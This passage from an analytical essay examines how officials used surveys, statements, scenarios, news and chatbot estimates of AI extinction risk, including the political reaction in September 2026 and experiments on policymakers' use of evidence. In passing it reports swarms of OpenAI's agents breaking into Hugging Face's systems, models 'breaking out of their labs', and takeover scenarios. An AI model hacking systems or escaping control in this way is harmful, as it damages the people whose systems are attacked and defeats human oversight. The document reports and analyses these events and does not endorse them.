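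For current systems, they suggested rules based on what an AI system can do rather than on forecasts, and asked committees to specify when the government should require an evaluation before release. An official can apply such a rule by testing the system, whereas a rule based on the probability of extinction would require her to decide whose estimate to believe.

The roadmap did include one number from outside experts. The senators endorsed spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI innovation, a level proposed by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission was set up to advise the government, and its figure was already in the form of a budget request. An appropriations committee can act on such a request directly, whereas a 5% chance of extinction would need several more steps of argument before anyone could vote on it. This is only one comparison,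 and the form of the number can't be the whole explanation, because spending on innovation also has more support in Congress than regulation does.

### Words instead of percentages

The British government addressed the same question a few weeks before the Senate did, and described the risk in words. Between April and September 2023 the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on science, consulted more than 50 experts for a paper on the most advanced AI systems. The paper, quoted in The Journal's *Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI* (2023), said that many experts consider an existential threat a "risk with very low likelihood and few plausible routes", but that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future systems could pose one.

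Both statements are consistent with a one-in-a-million chance and with a 5% chance. People ordinarily call 5% a low probability, so the British experts and the American survey respondents may not have disagreed much, though the wording is too vague to tell. This vagueness may have suited a government that had to represent a wide range of experts, but it left ministers free to remember whichever half of the judgment they preferred.

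Reports can also change whose view is being described. City A.M.'s *No10* reported that experts in the Government Office for Science considered the threat "highly unlikely". In The Journal's quotation, the officials were describing the view of many experts rather than stating their own. This matters because a minister might reasonably give more weight to her own scientific advisers' judgment than to their summary of what outsiders believe.

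Officials were preparing the paper for the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, which the government had already arranged, so the paper did not lead to that decision, the best-known British one of that autumn. In a discussion paper for the summit, the UK government noted that some experts thought some of the risks were overstated, and argued that the uncertainty called for more research. Omaar and the American senators made similar recommendations. When experts disagree, officials seem to turn fairly easily to asking for more research, which few people oppose and which commits nobody to a view of the risk. But they were not necessarily stalling. The Government Office for Science observed that there were not yet agreed metrics for dangerous characteristics of AI, which is a real obstacle to regulation and much the same gap that Young had complained of.

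A 2024 report that the US State Department commissioned from the company Gladstone AI did include percentages. They were informal estimates of catastrophic risk, which Gladstone collected from staff at leading AI laboratories. The AI Impacts survey probably under-represents these people. But informal conversations have no list of invited people and no response rate, so an official can't tell whether the staff who gave estimates were typical of their colleagues or the most eager to warn the government. She therefore can't use their estimates to correct the survey.

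### A sentence and a story

Russell did give the senators some evidence of other experts' views. He quoted a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had published on 30 May 2023 with the signatures of many AI researchers and company leaders. The signatories wanted the world to make preventing human extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the same statement later that year.

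A politician would understandably choose this statement over a survey, because she can read it aloud in ten seconds and name the people who signed it. She doesn't have to explain a median, and the sentence already contains a policy conclusion. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also suggests how much effort is appropriate, because governments have agencies, treaties and budgets for both. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* for guardrails, new institutions and the same level of effort that the world has put into nuclear risks.

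The sentence contains no probability, which probably made it easier to sign. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.5% and someone who puts it at 50% can both think preventing it should be a global priority. An official who reads the list of signatories therefore learns that they support this priority, but not how likely they think extinction is.

She also doesn't learn how common their view is. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* has the stated aims of opening up discussion and showing that a growing number of experts take the most severe risks seriously. Several hundred signatures can show that, but they would look the same whether the signatories made up 2% or 60% of the field. The AI Impacts surveys come closer to measuring the share, despite their low response rates, because they include people who would never have signed a public warning, such as those who put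 the risk at zero.

*AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a detailed story about how competition between AI developers could end in human extinction or a narrow escape. JD Vance, the US vice president, said that he had read it, which is direct evidence that it reached the top of a government. He did not necessarily accept it, however, and his remark doesn't connect it to any decision.

Unlike a percentage, a story can show an official who acts, in what order, and where a government might have stepped in, so she can ask whether her own department would have noticed in time. But a vivid sequence of events feels more likely than it is. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture and less probable as a whole, because that detail could turn out differently.

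British officials use scenarios for planning rather than as warnings. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes an earlier set, which the office developed in 2023 and published in 2025, as widely used across government and in regular demand. This is stronger evidence of use than exists for any survey figure before September 2026, but the office is describing its own work and doesn't name any decisions the scenarios informed.

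The earlier set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, also shows how easily scenarios could be mistaken for forecasts. The report drew on consultations with more than 70 experts, most of whom thought that policy intervention would be needed. It deliberately left out largely benign futures to confront policymakers with difficult problems. Because this was a planning choice, a minister cannot infer from the scenarios how likely a benign future is, and telling her that "the experts" foresee only trouble would misreport that choice as a prediction.

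### How a median changes on the way

Legislators and ministers may see survey results only in the news. AI Impacts says its first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. News outlets have reported the 5% median in contradictory ways.

Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority of researchers "thought there was a 5% chance", while the technology site Decrypt reported that only about 5% of researchers saw a high chance. Semafor's version suggests that most researchers agree on a modest but frightening risk, whereas Decrypt's suggests that a small minority is alarmed and nearly everyone else is calm. A supporter and an opponent of an AI bill could quote different versions and both believe they were citing the same survey.

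A median of 5% means that at least half the respondents answered 5% or more. It doesn't show how many answered exactly 5%, so it can't support Semafor's claim about a majority. Decrypt mistook the probability for a share of people. The difference is easier to see with twenty researchers whose answers are spread like those to the general question in 2023.

| Account | What it implies about twenty researchers |
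|---|---|
| Semafor | Eleven or more answered 5% |
| Decrypt | One saw a high chance and nineteen did not |
| The survey itself | About one answered 0%, at least ten answered 5% or more, eight or nine answered 10% or more, and about one answered 70% or more |

Decrypt's sentence would be roughly correct if "a high chance" meant 70% or more, but few readers would use such a high threshold for the end of humanity. If a 10% chance counts as high, the share is more than 40%.

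Semafor's article also reports that nearly 58% of the researchers "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences", and this figure is hard to interpret too. It is probably the share of respondents who gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, which would fit a median of 5%, although the wording suggests a yes-or-no question. If so, the 58% includes researchers who thought there was a 95% chance of avoiding such an outcome, and leaves out those who answered 1%, even though they also believe that AI *could* cause a catastrophe.

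Semafor could have corrected its first sentence, with hardly any added length, by writing that at least half the researchers saw a chance of 5% or more. The mistake probably arose because people who have never had to work with medians find it hard to keep track of two percentages at once, one for the researchers and one for the risk. A wish for drama doesn't explain it, since the correct version also sounds alarming.

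Advocates make mistakes too, even when they get the percentages right. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by two researchers from Bourgon's institute. It reports that 48% of respondents to the 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, without confusing the share of people with the size of the risk. But it calls the respondents "attendees" of two AI conferences, whereas AI Impacts had written to people who published papers there. Anyone with a ticket can attend a conference, so the mistake makes the respondents sound less expert than they were. An opponent could use it to dismiss a figure the site quoted to support its case.

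### When a chatbot supplies the figure

An aide who is unsure which newspaper to believe might ask a chatbot. Kauk put the general AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median estimate was 10%, and their estimates varied far less than researchers' do, with the middle 90% running from 3.5% to 15.8%. An aide who tried several of these models would probably conclude that the matter was fairly settled. Kauk warns that language models may convey a consensus about AI risk that people don't have.

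The 241 answers are not independent, because developers train their models on much of the same text, including published polls and extensive discussion of them. Of the short explanations given with the estimates, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks more models may have drawn on such sources without mentioning them. If the shared text is wrong about the risk, the models will tend to make similar errors, and asking more of them won't correct this.

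Most of the models can't have been repeating the newest survey, whose median was also 10%. AI Impacts published that result in September 2026, but half the models in the study had come out by early March, and none had web access during the test. When developers collected the models' training data, the published median for this exact question was 5%. Newer models also didn't give higher estimates than older ones.

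The models may instead have picked up the 10% median from the question about losing control of AI, or the round "10%" that prominent researchers often mention. Kauk also thinks the answers may have been shaped by the further training that developers use to make models behave as they want. In any of these cases, the match with the 2024 survey would be partly a coincidence and would not be independent confirmation.

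The figure an aide receives also depends on which model she uses. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. Expensive models tend to be more capable, and Kauk mentions that more capable models may estimate the danger more accurately, but doesn't claim to have shown this, since price is an imperfect measure of capability and the models may differ in many other ways. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its estimate, though it raised the upper end of the range the model gave.

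The same model can give different answers to the same question. Kauk asked each question five times and averaged the answers, because only about half the variation among single answers reflected lasting differences between models and their settings. An aide who asks once and copies the reply into a briefing note does not average out the rest of that variation.

The models' answers were even more uniform on the cause of a catastrophe. Given four options, they chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers and almost never chose malicious use. AI Impacts did not ask researchers to choose among these causes, so its survey offers no direct comparison. The experts in the MIT study ranked weapons and cyberattacks, which are mostly matters of misuse, as their top concerns. They were asked about AI risks in general, while the models were asked about the worst outcome, but a legislator who got her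 idea of the threat from a chatbot might well overlook the risk that this panel found most pressing.

Kauk proposes testing whether the estimates persist when developers keep published figures out of the training data. The test would be expensive because it requires training a capable model from scratch on carefully filtered text. It will also get harder as more articles repeat the 10% figure, including articles about the language models' answers.

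## The political response to researchers' estimates in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a series of posts on X. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The posts drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*.

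The posts, as quoted by news outlets, contained no probability. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. By Wednesday, members of both parties were demanding new rules for AI. The case that Hubinger's estimate moved policymakers looks weaker after a closer reading of what the officials said and when, even though the estimate and the demands came almost together.

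### Who cited a probability

Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said on the television programme *The View* that he had read Coxon's whole thread and found it "highly concerning". He said it reminded him of an episode of his podcast from the year before, in which he asked Elon Musk for the odds that AI destroys humanity and Musk answered "10-20%".

So Cruz was repeating Musk's number, not Hubinger's, and had remembered it for at least eight months. This is decent evidence that a famous person's estimate is memorable, but poor evidence that it shaped Cruz's policy. According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, Cruz described the bill he was negotiating as one about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which is much narrower than the destruction of humanity he had asked Musk about.

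Most of the others reacted to the resignation or to events. Ted Lieu, a House Democrat, called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for passing his bill to require a "kill switch" in powerful AI systems. The number was a joke, but it suggests that he already held this view before the post. The Indian Express reported that Senator Mark Kelly wrote that Washington needed to wake up, and that Anna Paulina Luna, a House Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Neither gave a probability in the remarks the newspaper quoted.

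Senator Bernie Sanders cited a recent poll of voters, not researchers. He said it showed that Americans "overwhelmingly want to ban artificial super intelligence" and to pause development until there are safety standards.

Politicians made a second round of statements after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development on the weekend of 12 September. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, and Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, both tied their demands directly to what the chief executives had said, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*, a repost of a CNBC article. Ursula von der Leyen made a similar argument in her annual speech to the European Parliament, saying that if the people developing the technology are clear, politicians should be too, according to the Romanian news site Digi24. She had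 also relied on developers' alarm in 2023, when she quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement.

| Official | What the official pointed to | Probability quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Ted Cruz | Coxon's posts and a conversation with Musk | "10-20%" |
| Ted Lieu | Coxon's posts | None |
| Bernie Sanders | A poll of voters and warnings from AI developers | None |
| Hakeem Jeffries, Josh Shapiro | The chief executives' statements | None |
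| Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal | Break-ins by groups of AI agents | None |
| Ursula von der Leyen | The developers' warnings | None |
| Donald Trump | The race with China | None |

President Trump said on 10 September that he was not worried about AI causing extinction, only about losing to China. Four days later he called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax".

The table can't rule out that Hubinger's figure frightened people who didn't repeat it, and reporters may have left out remarks that cited it. But if the figure had been the main reason officials were persuaded, at least a few would probably have cited it that week, when they were all looking for ways to sound urgent.

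William Lawrence, a Democrat who was running for a House seat in Michigan and won it in November, used a percentage to name a level of risk at which he would want a pause. He said that "even a 5% chance" of a bioweapon, of authoritarians entrenching themselves with AI, or of a rogue AI hacker taking down the economy was too great a risk, Common Dreams reported. He did not offer the 5% as an estimate, and said he couldn't see the future. A survey median that rose from 5% to 10% would make no difference to someone with that rule, though one that fell to 0.1% might.

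### The polls in circulation

Sanders' poll was probably the one that Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, released on 9 September. The firm asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced the week before. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human cognition, and would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules. Of those polled, 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it.

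The poll came out one day after the resignation, so the firm must have done much of the work, and probably most of the interviews, before the public had heard of Coxon. Voters apparently liked the proposal already. But the poll asked about a pause, a ban and a regulator in a single question, so it can't show which of them people liked. Sanders had announced the bill before the poll came out, so the poll can only have helped him argue for it, which is a symbolic use of research.

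On 16 September, Politico published a larger poll that Public First had conducted in six countries. The headline result was that 63% of Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. According to Common Dreams, that figure covers everyone who saw a risk between "moderate" and "certain", so it includes people who think extinction is unlikely but worth worrying about. Neither Common Dreams nor Digi24 gives the number of people interviewed.

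The same poll offered a choice between pausing AI development to reduce the risks and continuing it for "significant benefits". Americans preferred a pause by 48% to 31%. Digi24's figures for support for a pause range from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, so in most of the countries a pause was the most common choice but fell short of the majority that Digi24 reports. Trump's voters were split, 44% for a pause and 40% against.

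A poll can't count people who want AI companies to go more slowly unless it offers that option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In another September poll, by AP-NORC, 64% said AI was developing "too fast". A senator could fairly tell colleagues that voters were uneasy and favoured more caution, but would have less support for claiming that most of them wanted a halt.

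### What else could explain the response

Nearly all the bills that legislators promoted that week predated the warning. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were working on a bill that built on one they had taken through committee in the previous Congress. Thune had said in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Lieu had introduced his kill-switch bill over the summer. In June, Jay Obernolte, a House Republican, had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would make the largest developers publish and follow safety plans.

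Coxon and Hubinger therefore can't have given legislators these ideas, but they may have made the ideas seem more urgent. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes the warnings as renewing interest in existing proposals, which fits the dates.

In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, working together, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. In September, Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote on their bill for a federal testing programme. They said that recent hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger to computer systems. Their letter is unusually direct evidence of what persuades policymakers, because the senators named what they found convincing, and it was an event rather than a forecast. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, also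 listed models "breaking out of their labs" among her reasons, along with the resignations.

The attack doesn't explain the timing, because it was two months old when Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* described a flurry of proposals on 9 September. The chief executives had not yet made their appeal, and everyone had known the date of the midterm elections for years. Coxon's posts are the obvious reason so many legislators spoke that day, but other AI news that Wednesday may also have prompted them. OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules, and Anthropic published a report on hacking by its own agents.

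Earlier warnings offer a rough comparison. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned in February and wrote that the "world is in peril". The Los Angeles Times reported that in July employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including co-founders, signed an open letter urging the US government to coordinate a global slowdown. The Korea Times says the reaction to Coxon was broader than to previous statements by staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. A warning from insiders is evidently not enough on its own to cause a broad reaction, and the number of insiders doesn't seem to matter much either, since the July letter had many signatories. My guess is that the July attack had made such warnings easier to believe, but Coxon's wording was also blunter and his posts happened to spread.

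Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) report in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* that until the weekend of 12 September, much of the AI debate in Washington and in the Senate races had concerned data centres and their electricity use. Candidates already campaigning on AI could easily add a new complaint. But the campaign left little time to legislate, because the House was due to sit for one more week before election day and the Senate for three.

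It is harder to find anyone whose beliefs changed, though remarks to reporters are a noisy measure of belief. Thune, Cruz, Sanders and Lieu had all held roughly the same positions in August as they did in September. When asked whether AI was an existential threat, Thune said only that there were "some potential consequential risks", and he complained about people who always imagine the worst case. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said within a few days that Congress should not smother innovation, that "we may need to do something", and that the companies could regulate themselves.

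The legislators most likely to have changed their views are those who, according to The Korea Times, don't often speak forcefully in debates about AI. Some of them may have become more worried. But nobody had asked them beforehand how likely they thought a catastrophe was, so their statements could equally reflect a new sense of what their voters wanted to hear.

### One researcher's 10% and 1,580 researchers' 10%

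AI Impacts published its fourth survey in the same month, with a median of 10%. The survey is far better evidence of what AI researchers think than Hubinger's post, yet the post got a headline in the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper asked whether there was really a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone, and answered without citing any survey of experts. At a demonstration outside the European Parliament in Brussels, an organiser for the campaign group PauseAI said that nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of exploding in mid-air. Digi24 traces the one-in-ten figure to Hubinger.

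Journalists made some use of expert surveys. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), an explainer that Axios published on 9 September, includes a chart from the MIT study of 272 experts, with estimates between 12.8% and 21.5% for the categories it names. Those are chances of a catastrophe by 2030, for which the study sets a much lower threshold than extinction. But the article is about extinction and also cites estimates of 20% from Musk and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, so a hurried reader could easily take all the figures for estimates of the same thing.

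Hubinger's estimate was more newsworthy than the survey. It came from a named person whose job is to make Anthropic's models safe, it had a deadline, and it concerned the death of all humans rather than "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". It was also part of a story about a resignation. The survey had none of these features, and its answers dated from December 2024.

Some of this attention was reasonable. Hubinger works with systems that most of the survey's respondents have never seen. He was also speaking against the apparent interest of his employer, Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, and people tend to trust a witness who has something to lose. In the Public First poll, adults in all six countries leaned towards thinking that laboratory staff sincerely believed their warnings and were not just marketing their products.

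Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser quoted by Hindustan Times, explained the reaction by saying it was "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher". That may well be true of most members of the House, but it can't be true of the senators who organised or attended the 2023 forums, where Bengio and Russell gave similar warnings in person.

The same messengers put other people off. Trump treated it as suspicious that industry leaders would ask for rules that might bankrupt them. The Los Angeles Times mentions cynics who think the big companies want regulation to keep out competitors. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by late October Washington was "losing patience with AI leaders". The irritation was with executives rather than researchers, but a legislator who distrusts the company may not distinguish between them. A survey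 of academics has an advantage here because most respondents have no company to promote.

The comparison suggests that an estimate gets more political attention when an insider gives it during a crisis. It can't show how much of that is due to the insider, because the wording, the deadline and the surrounding news also differed. Some officials may also have spoken before AI Impacts released its results, although the 2023 round had been available to all of them for more than two years. The survey may also have reached congressional staff without the press reporting it. To isolate the effect of the source, a researcher would have to show officials the same estimate on the same day and vary only the name attached to it.

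In the reports from September 2026, no named official used either Hubinger's figure or the survey's in a public argument.

### What became of the bills

For a few days the Thune-Klobuchar bill seemed to be making progress. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it as early as the following week. The negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" that would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof of those steps and send government auditors to test products. Negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and to stop states from enforcing their own laws on some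 of the same risks.

Like the proposals at the 2023 forum, these provisions don't require an estimate of the probability of extinction. Neither does the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Under a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, the government could halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people, as Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports. Someone would still have to judge how likely the harm was, but only for one model over a short period, which the AI Impacts survey doesn't cover.

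By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Semafor that there was no bipartisan agreement and that any markup, the committee session where members amend and vote on a bill, would have to wait until after the election. "I'm frustrated by that," he said (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Less than a week earlier Thune had said of AI that "the threats are real", but recognizing the risk had not settled what the law should say.

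In November Cruz hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk "in the next Congress", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. The senators do not appear to have introduced their bill by early December.

Other proposals got little further. Sanders and Casar introduced theirs in September as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by 18 November, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey of pending bills, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). By then Trahan, its Democratic co-author, was rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The Republican Brett Guthrie backed Lieu on the kill switch and said on 8 October that he hoped to "get something done" in the session after the election.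 Both men rejected slowing AI development, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

Officials who could act alone moved faster. In September, Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would have internal and external auditors assess safety. Later that month, Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered state agencies to consider whether the most advanced models need a mandatory kill switch, and Oregon's governor ordered safeguards for the AI systems that her state buys. These decisions are the most likely to have come later, or not at all, without the events of September. The governors faced the same warnings, attacks, polls and elections as everyone else, so it is impossible to tell which was decisive. Newsom's best-known step, signing a law on independent AI auditors on 9 September,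 was not a response to these events, because the legislature had passed the law before Coxon resigned.

The midterms gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. The question combined AI with data centres, so the poll can't show how many voters were thinking about extinction and how many were thinking about their electricity bills.

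In early December there was still no clear consensus on what a law should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Democrats will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most legislation requires. To override a Trump veto, they would need eleven Republican senators and about thirty House Republicans.

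## Experiments that give officials expert evidence or poll results

In September 2026 officials were facing the resignation, the hacking and the polls at the same time, so nobody can say which of these influenced them. Randomised experiments avoid this problem, but researchers have run few of them on officials. Scott et al. (2023) tested a new way of emailing research to US state legislators, and write that very little earlier work had used experiments to measure whether such efforts affect policymakers' use of evidence.

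### Emails about AI to state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, ran the experiment closest to AI risk. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy and invited them to a webinar. Some offices received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was mistakenly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others received neutral facts about AI with a fact sheet. The control group received only a description of the think tank and a link to its website. Each kind of email came in two versions, one about economic and international competition and one about ethics.

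The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link to read more, registered for the webinar, or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email, and stories raised it by 34%.

The gap between 28% and 34% is probably due to chance. The researchers call stories "just as effective" as expert information, and in a later summary Schiff and Schiff give the figure for stories as 30%. For a rough calculation, suppose each kind of email went to a third of the offices, about 2,400, and 10% of the control group engaged. Expert information would then have brought in about 311 offices and stories about 326, a difference that chance alone would often produce. Nearly half the control group would have had to engage before a gap of this size could be distinguished from chance, and that would be an unusually high rate for an unsolicited email.

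The evidence that both emails did better than the control email is more convincing, though the links may explain part of the difference. Offices that received the control email could only click through to an organisation's website, while the others could open a fact sheet or a story, which gave them a better reason to click.

The experiment also measured exposure and interest rather than changes of mind. A click shows that somebody in the office, quite possibly an aide, wanted to know more. An aide may open a fact sheet because she already worries about AI, or because she thinks AI risk is nonsense and wants to see what the other side is arguing. Neither version of the emails was about catastrophe, so the experiment can't show how legislators would react to a probability of extinction.

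Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more, as did those in legislatures with more staff and resources. The first result suggests that information has more effect while a subject is new. If so, the same emails might have less effect today, when AI is in the news every week and many legislators have already taken a position.

Lawmakers' response may also depend on whose story they read. In five randomised trials, researchers at Penn State sent between 5,946 and 11,212 emails about addiction to lawmakers who had already taken up the subject. Some emails contained only information, while others added the sender's own story or another person's. In Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*, the team suggests that lawmakers may find a retold story inauthentic and engage less with it. If that holds for AI, a researcher describing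 the company he has just left would get more attention than a campaign group quoting him.

### Expert conclusions and party loyalty

Other experiments have measured beliefs and policy positions directly, though not on AI. *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021) surveyed 690 American state and local policymakers, including some legislative staff, about three disputed policies. The sample had almost equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. On each issue, about half of those asked read one sentence saying that experts from several universities had examined the question and reached a conclusion. Everyone then guessed what share of the relevant experts held that view, and said whether they supported the policy.

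| What the experts had concluded | Rise in estimated agreement among experts | Shift in policy support towards the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Needle exchanges, which give drug users clean needles, do not increase drug use | 10% of the scale | 4% of the scale, which could be chance |
| Genetically modified food is safe to eat | 8% | 8% |
| Rent control does not increase the overall supply of affordable housing | 14% | 9% |

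A shift of 8% or 9% is about half a step on a seven-point scale. That is a fair amount for one sentence, but officials answered moments after reading it, and Lee did not test whether the shift lasted.

Lee measured what officials think *experts* believe, which makes the experiment unusually relevant to surveys of AI researchers. Grace wants her survey to correct the assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and Lee's results suggest that even a short message can correct this kind of mistake. But the correction may have little effect on officials' own views. Officials who read about needle exchanges came to think that more experts were on one side, but hardly changed their own position. Someone who opposes needle exchanges because she thinks the state shouldn't assist drug use has no reason to change her mind when she learns that they don't increase it. A legislator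 who opposes AI regulation because she fears losing to China has similarly little reason to change her mind when she learns what the median researcher thinks.

Lee's main conclusion is that policymakers moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party. However, on rent control, which Democrats tend to favour, an expert message opposing the policy raised opposition from about 49% to 70% among Republicans but only from about 13% to 18% among Democrats. The other two issues showed no clear difference between the parties. Lee says his results support the idea that officials want to be accurate, but he accepts that the results don't rule out partisan reasoning as well.

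In *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, Hicks, Bondi and colleagues re-ran the analysis and found it almost perfectly replicable. That makes a calculation error unlikely, but it doesn't show that a new group of officials would respond the same way.

Better information doesn't necessarily reduce disagreement between the parties either. In *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021) asked American officials and the public the same factual questions. Officials got more of the facts right, but Democratic and Republican officials disagreed as much as Democratic and Republican voters did.

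Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret information about public and private service providers. The politicians were more likely to misread it when the right answer conflicted with their existing attitudes. Giving them more evidence strengthened this bias, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

The Danish results may look worse because the two tasks were different. Lee told officials what the experts had concluded, while the Danish politicians had to work out the conclusion. A survey of AI researchers also leaves readers with a lot to interpret. In the latest round, a sceptical legislator can point to the quarter of researchers who answered 1% or less, and a worried one to the quarter who answered 25% or more. Presenting the results in full could therefore give each legislator more support for the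 view she already holds. An experiment could test this by showing some legislators only the median and others the full range.

### Evidence about what works

Officials seem to distinguish between strong and weak evidence, at least when the difference is obvious. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment with 232 elected local officials in the United States, including mayors, councillors and school board members. Each read either strong or weak evidence on two of four policies: cash assistance, rent control, stand-your-ground laws on self-defence, and focused deterrence, a crime-reduction method. Strong evidence came from several studies with large samples. Weak evidence came from one small study or an anecdote, such as a local news story about a cash programme in Birmingham, Alabama. Strong evidence raised support by about one point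 on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence hardly changed it.

A survey of AI researchers is hard to classify. With 1,580 respondents, it looks like a large study, but a large sample doesn't make researchers good forecasters. An official who judges evidence by the number of participants could easily give the survey too much weight.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira et al., 2021) reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they heard them. They valued studies with larger samples more highly, but did not distinguish between studies done in rich and poor countries. They may have had good reasons for this, but where a study was done can greatly affect whether its results apply in Brazil.

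Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville, in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2020), found that the policymakers in their experiments paid too little attention to how uncertain an estimate was and responded more to good news about a programme than to bad news. If policymakers treated forecasts of AI risk the same way, they would take a median of 10% as more exact than it is and change their views more after a reassuring survey than after an alarming one. But the experiments were about the effects of development programmes, and people may react differently to news about a danger.

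The other Brazilian experiment gives the clearest evidence that research can change what a government does. The researchers invited mayors to an information session at the annual convention of the National Confederation of Municipalities. A presentation explained that reminder letters encourage taxpayers to pay, and officials received a printed summary. According to Columbia Business School, when the researchers checked 15 to 24 months later, the information had raised the probability that a municipality was sending the letters by 10 percentage points, or 33%. These figures imply that about 40% of municipalities whose officials had learned about the research were sending reminders, compared with about 30% of the others.

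This is instrumental use of research, and it lasted for more than a year. The mayors learned that a particular measure worked, which is *r* in the inequality *r* × *p* × *L* > *C*. They already knew that some people weren't paying their taxes, so *p* was not in doubt, and they could easily see that letters are cheap, so *C* was low. A survey of AI researchers, by contrast, supplies only *p*, the probability of catastrophe. A mayor could also send the letters without anybody's permission, whereas a legislator needs a majority to pass a measure.

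Together, the experiments suggest that evidence is most likely to change policy when officials can act on it themselves, when it shows a clear effect, and when neither party has much at stake. This comparison is loose because the studies also differ in country, kind of official and method. Nobody has varied these three conditions within a single experiment.

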